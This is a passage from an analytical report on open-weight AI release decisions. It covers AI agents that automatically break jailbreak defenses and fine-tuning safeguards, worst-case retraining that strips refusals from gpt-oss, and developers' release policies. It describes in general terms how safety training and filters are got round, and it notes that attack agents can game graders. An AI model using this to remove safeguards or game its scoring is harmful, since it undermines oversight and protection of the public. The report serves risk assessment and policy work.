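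In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. The agents may have seen published attacks on some of the defenses during training. This exposure probably didn't help much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate in the earlier tests. The models tested are now more than a year old, so these figures are best read as a lower limit on what current agents can do.

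*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder task of inventing general methods for finding prompts that defeat a language model's defenses. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and improved on all of them. Against one open-weight safety filter, their best method succeeded on up to 80% of test requests, while existing methods stayed below 50%. Against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, success rose from 82% to 100%.

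The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. This limitation matters less here because known methods with better settings also broke most of the fine-tuning defenses described so far. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should be tested with automated attack research before anyone accepts it. Only months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that automated attacks on language models were slow, expensive and usually worse than human experts.

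Some of the same researchers then turned to cryptography. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models 191 schemes to attack. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes that people already knew how to break, and between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack at full strength. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke 32 of the 49 schemes in the first group, compared with 42 for the best closed model, so attackers can already run a capable assistant privately.

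Some of these successes exploited gaps in a scheme's specification rather than deep mathematical flaws, while others were new research. Two models independently found a way to recover the full secret key of the SpoC scheme. Another attack exposed an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme, which suggests that a proof may not settle the contest over open weights. The harder tasks are still far from solved.

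None of these benchmarks includes defenses against harmful fine-tuning, but attacking such defenses seems well suited to automation. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run it to see whether it works. The AES result was much harder to check, and two researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in it. An attack on a defended model is closer to the HAWK case, since a program can run the training and score the result. But the scoring is less reliable, and an agent that searches for high scores may find harmless answers that the grader marks as harmful.

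Automation would make attacks cheaper to discover as well as to run. Suppose $4,000 of the $5,000 in the earlier example pays for an expert to find a way around the defense, and the rest pays for computing. If an AI agent can do the expert's part for $100, the total falls to $1,100 even if chip prices stay the same. A developer can run the same agents before release and fix what they find, but an attacker can try again with every generation of agents that comes out afterward.

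## How should removable safeguards affect the decision to release weights?

If a determined attacker can remove a model's safeguards, the developer should judge the model by what it can do after the attacker retrains it. Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated danger by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release, objected that such figures describe only the version the developer publishes. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored above 20%, their estimate for human experts.

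### OpenAI's worst-case test

The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The attackers in the 2023 demonstrations had spent less than $250. The researchers played this better-funded attacker, using the company's best training methods. They removed the model's refusals almost completely without lowering its general ability, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI that can improve itself, but the researchers left this out because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

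The team wanted to know whether the retrained model came close to the level that OpenAI's policy calls High, and whether it could do more harm than models anyone could already download. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests, which the team ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most of OpenAI's own tests, another open model already scored at or near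 the level gpt-oss had reached before retraining.

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The published model had never refused these tasks, so the attacker gained nothing by removing refusals. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon or misusing its tools. No version beat o3, and in simulated computer networks every model failed every task without hints from the researchers. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not advance what the most capable models could do, and it published the weights.

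These results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a failed attempt to make a model dangerous may just have been badly run. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small, better supporting software might have helped the model, and they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. But they retrained only gpt-oss and not the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

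METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones. The review was narrow, since OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review, and METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request.

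METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the retrained model came to High. METR also pointed out that the threat model left out the possibility that a well-funded biology company would retrain gpt-oss for its own research and publish the result, which a weaker attacker could then use as a starting point.

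Comparing a model with the best closed ones is also less reassuring than it was in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the leading US models in July 2026. The developer of a model that strong can't use a large lead by closed models as an argument that it is safe.

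### Thinking Machines

OpenAI is no longer the only developer known to have run such a test. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026, and published its release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), 16 days later. The policy describes refusals as shallow safeguards and makes release depend on whether the model is safe, even after someone removes its guardrails, and whether the world around it is ready.

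According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organizations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Some tests used versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, since the model handles images and sound and is easy to customize.

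Inkling could meet this standard fairly easily because stronger open models already existed. On one test of computer tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scored 82.7%, according to the model card. The company says that a model that doesn't advance dangerous abilities is not necessarily safe to release.

The question about readiness mainly concerns defenders. A company that learns early what a new model can do has time to fix its software before attackers get the same model. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in stages, beginning with a small group that uses the model on the developer's servers. Later stages could include monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and the last might be publication of the weights. Until the weights are published, the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access.

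The policy does not yet specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or how to measure readiness, and Thinking Machines lists both as open questions. The company sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to recommend that stage, though a provider that holds the weights does have more ways to stop an attack.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy on December 3, 2026. It had already joined 16 other Chinese companies in promising to test their models for severe threats (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it had not disclosed its conditions for releasing weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs one approval for use on DeepSeek's servers and another for publication of its weights.

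TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns each model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The conditions in the table apply to publishing weights.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
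| L2 | At least as high as the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | An analysis against fixed red lines, strict safety measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as high as the leading models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

The boundaries between the tiers move as other developers release models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as capable as before.

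Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before deciding whether to publish a model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is a sensible minimum, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters. But the model still has its trained refusals, and an attacker can remove those too by retraining it. Neither Liu nor Cheng (2026), who describes the policy in more detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, mentions testing a retrained model.

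Cheng reports that DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safety measures reduce the risk enough. A model's inclinations matter if it might cause harm without anyone tampering with it. They are of little use in assessing deliberate misuse of open weights, since an attacker can change those inclinations with a little fine-tuning.

For models in L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safety measures that still work after release. Few measures have done so, and filtering the pretraining data has the best record. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). TAR and RepNoise were designed to remove abilities from finished models, but attackers restored much of what was removed. A developer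 who removes an ability should therefore retrain the altered model to check whether the ability returns.

DeepSeek records the L3 safety margin internally, so outsiders can't check it. They can't check OpenAI's threshold for High either. Cheng notes that nobody has settled how to measure such a margin. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

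Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week earlier, shows how much DeepSeek's current protection depends on its filters. DeepSeek commissioned this outside evaluation but could not revise or veto it. Testers used the model through its programming interface, with and without guardrails. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The testers did not retrain the weights, so even the unguarded results may understate what an attacker could do.

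Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested. That would probably put the model in L1. Weak safeguards and dangerous abilities are separate problems, so a developer can publish a poorly protected model without adding much danger if the model can't do much harm.

### Releasing weights without a retraining test

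Meta released Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, without testing the effects of malicious fine-tuning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says Meta left out such tests because it assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. Meta says it intends to explore them in future.

The assumption is hard to defend. The 2023 attacks were cheap and needed little data, and one expert can publish an altered model for anyone to download. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also finds that coding assistants are lowering the skill needed to retrain specialized biology models.

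Meta compared Code World Model with three other open-weight models and found it about as capable or less capable in the areas tested. For example, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. But the evaluators noticed that the models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training. If safety training holds back one model more than another, comparing the published versions can give the wrong ranking, and it would be fairer to retrain them all first.

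The missing test probably didn't affect the decision to release Code World Model much, because the model was small and other open models did better on several tests. The same omission would matter far more for a model that outperformed the others.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. It wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

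Amodei argues that open weights can carry more risk because guardrails are very difficult to apply and nobody can recall a released model. Even so, Anthropic wants tests to determine whether a particular open model is more dangerous and whether its developer can reduce the risk. The statement doesn't list retraining the model as part of those tests. Without that step, an open model could pass a mandatory test because of refusals that an attacker would soon remove.

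The five approaches make different assumptions about tamper resistance.

| Developer | Test on a retrained model | Main ground for releasing weights | Assumption about safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | The retrained model does not reach High and adds little to existing open models | An attacker can remove refusals |
| Thinking Machines, for Inkling | Yes | No material increase in risk over existing open models | Refusals are shallow, but keeping out dangerous knowledge might work |
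| DeepSeek, from December 2026 | Not mentioned, but it tests without service filters | The model's tier in each area of risk | Some safety measures still work after release |
| Meta, for Code World Model | No | No more dangerous than existing open models | Likely attackers lack the skill to retrain the model |
| Anthropic, as a proposal for all developers | Not specified | Passing mandatory safety tests | Guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights |

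None of these developers relies on the kind of tamper-resistant safeguard TAR was meant to provide. OpenAI and Thinking Machines based their decisions on what the model could do without its refusals, which is the safer approach while no such safeguard has survived serious attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected this approach to stop being enough. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need ways to keep users from tuning models toward certain tasks.

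### Marginal risk and cumulative risk

Most of these release decisions depend at least partly on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. If a web search already gives people the same dangerous information, a model that repeats it adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies of open models should measure this added harm, and found that most studies of misuse at the time had not. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in a 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor them.

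The argument is sound for a single release, but it can approve a series of releases that nobody would have approved together. Let H(c) be the expected harm when the most capable open-weight model has dangerous ability c. A release that raises this ability from c₀ to c₁ has a marginal risk of

H(c₁) − H(c₀)

After n releases the marginal risks add up to

H(cₙ) − H(c₀)

because everything in between cancels out. Suppose developers accept any release that adds less than $20 million in expected harm. Ten releases that each add $10 million all pass, and together they add $100 million.

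Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. According to Cheng, DeepSeek will record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model. A fixed limit such as High can stop the series as long as the developer doesn't raise it whenever a rival releases a stronger model, but it binds only the developers who adopt it.

### When one developer holds back

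By the same marginal argument, a developer who withholds weights prevents very little harm if a comparable model is already available, because an attacker will use that one, as in the earlier cost example. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a stronger form of this argument, that bad people will get open models regardless and good people can use them to defend themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise expects that restrictions won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers and may favor large AI companies.

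This argument is strongest for a model that trails the best open ones. It doesn't justify releasing a model that is well ahead of them, because attackers have no comparable open model to use instead. Holding such a model back delays the danger until another developer catches up. That may take less than the 6 to 12 months cited earlier, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as catching up with closed ones in a few months.

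The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations early access so they could prepare. A few months can be enough to fix a serious flaw in a program, but they help much less against a new biological virus, since Amodei estimates that biological defense would take years even in the best case. The gap between closed and open models could therefore be long enough to prepare for software attacks but much too short to prepare for biological ones.

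People who favor open release also argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect on security uncertain. Nobody has measured that effect well enough to settle the disagreement, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

### Why the decision can't be undone

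A wrong decision costs more when the developer can't reverse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that tests have missed a dangerous ability, and that this ability would cause $10 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer discovers the problem and withdraws it after two months, the expected harm is

0.05 × 2 × $10 million = $1 million

If the weights are public and the harm continues for two years until defenses catch up, the expected harm is $12 million. The model and the chance of a mistake are the same in both cases, but the expected harm from the open release is 12 times as high. A developer of open weights therefore has reason to test more thoroughly and leave a wider safety margin.

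The harm also depends on attacks discovered after release, so a developer should expect attackers to improve somewhat on the methods used in a retraining test. OpenAI's test assumed a generous budget but did not try to predict later methods. Staged release helps with dangers that appear during the monitored stages, but it can't reveal everything an attacker will do once monitoring stops.

Some proposals would permanently keep the weights of the strongest models from the general public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that more advanced models should face stricter conditions and that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users. This would preserve some of the research benefits. But each user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would leave the developer in the same position as after a public release.

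### What the public gains from open weights

The decision should also take into account the benefits of openness. DeepSeek says that publishing weights speeds up research and innovation, lets outsiders check how a model behaves, and allows organizations to keep their data on their own machines. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open weights. Researchers also need the protected weights to retest a published defense.

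Another benefit of releasing weights is competition. Developers of closed models stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warn that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. DeepSeek, Meta and Thinking Machines have the opposite interest, because they compete partly through open releases. These interests are a good reason to want published test results from everyone, but they don't show that either side is wrong about the risks.

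Most of the benefits of releasing weights don't depend on the newest dangerous ability. A model that can't help with a biological attack is just as useful for private data analysis or for studying how refusals work. If developers could separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, they could release weights far more safely. Thinking Machines is pursuing this but says that a capable model might work out what its developer filtered out. Anthropic mentions research on training models in separable modules as another promising approach.

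### How people use modified models

People have altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues also cite research on versions built specifically for malicious tasks. The harm from image models is well documented. According to a summary in *Open Source Safety*, NTIA acknowledged in its 2024 report that people were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and sexual images of people without their consent.

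There is much less evidence of serious harm from modified text models. A count of altered models shows that people often remove safeguards, but not what they do afterward. Some have legitimate reasons. One of the "uncensored" models that Wallace and colleagues cite is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity published openly. Other people may want fiction or frank medical answers that the original model would refuse.

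Harm from open text models could also be more common than recorded, because no one can monitor private copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a disclosure in September 2026 that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A company can search its own records for such use, but it would have had no records if the same person had run an open model at home. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that serious misuse is rare.

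Image generators also show that marginal risk can be high even when a model has no frontier capabilities. Making abuse images requires no advanced reasoning, so comparing models' scientific or hacking ability would not have revealed the danger. Worst-case tests need to cover ordinary crimes as well as catastrophic ones. Thinking Machines tested for a broad range of harms, but OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss covered only biology and cybersecurity.

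### Public rules

The US debate has focused more on China than on tampering. Early in President Trump's second term, CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* warned that DeepSeek's design lets users alter its safety mechanisms, and contrasted it with open models made secure by strong guardrails. But users can alter the safety mechanisms of any open-weight model, and guardrails have not prevented this. *Red Lines*, a think tank report from June 2026, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems released with open weights, and calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US security.

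The release of Kimi K3 made the debate more urgent. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying US models through distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights. Willison notes that the letter also defends distillation as a normal way to develop models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

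Amodei's objection to barring US businesses from using Chinese models is convincing as far as misuse is concerned. Attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding US companies, and a ban would not affect the copies attackers already have. Limits on chips or distillation could slow the development of strong open models, but they would not make released models harder to retrain.

China has its own export-control catalogue, to which it added AI techniques such as personalized recommendation in August 2020. Export controls govern which technology may leave a country. They could delay some open releases, but they don't set a standard for how a model must behave after retraining.

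The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with tampering more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk commit to a written safety framework and to safety measures that resist deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, well enough for the way they release the model. The code also asks developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since an attacker would gain little by stealing such a model.

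A developer can meet the requirement on fine-tuning attacks partly by controlling the fine-tuning service if the model is closed, but loses that control by publishing the weights. No safeguard built into open weights has yet held up well in independent tests with strong attacks, so the developer would have to show that the model poses an acceptable risk even after an attacker has retrained it. That requires the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.
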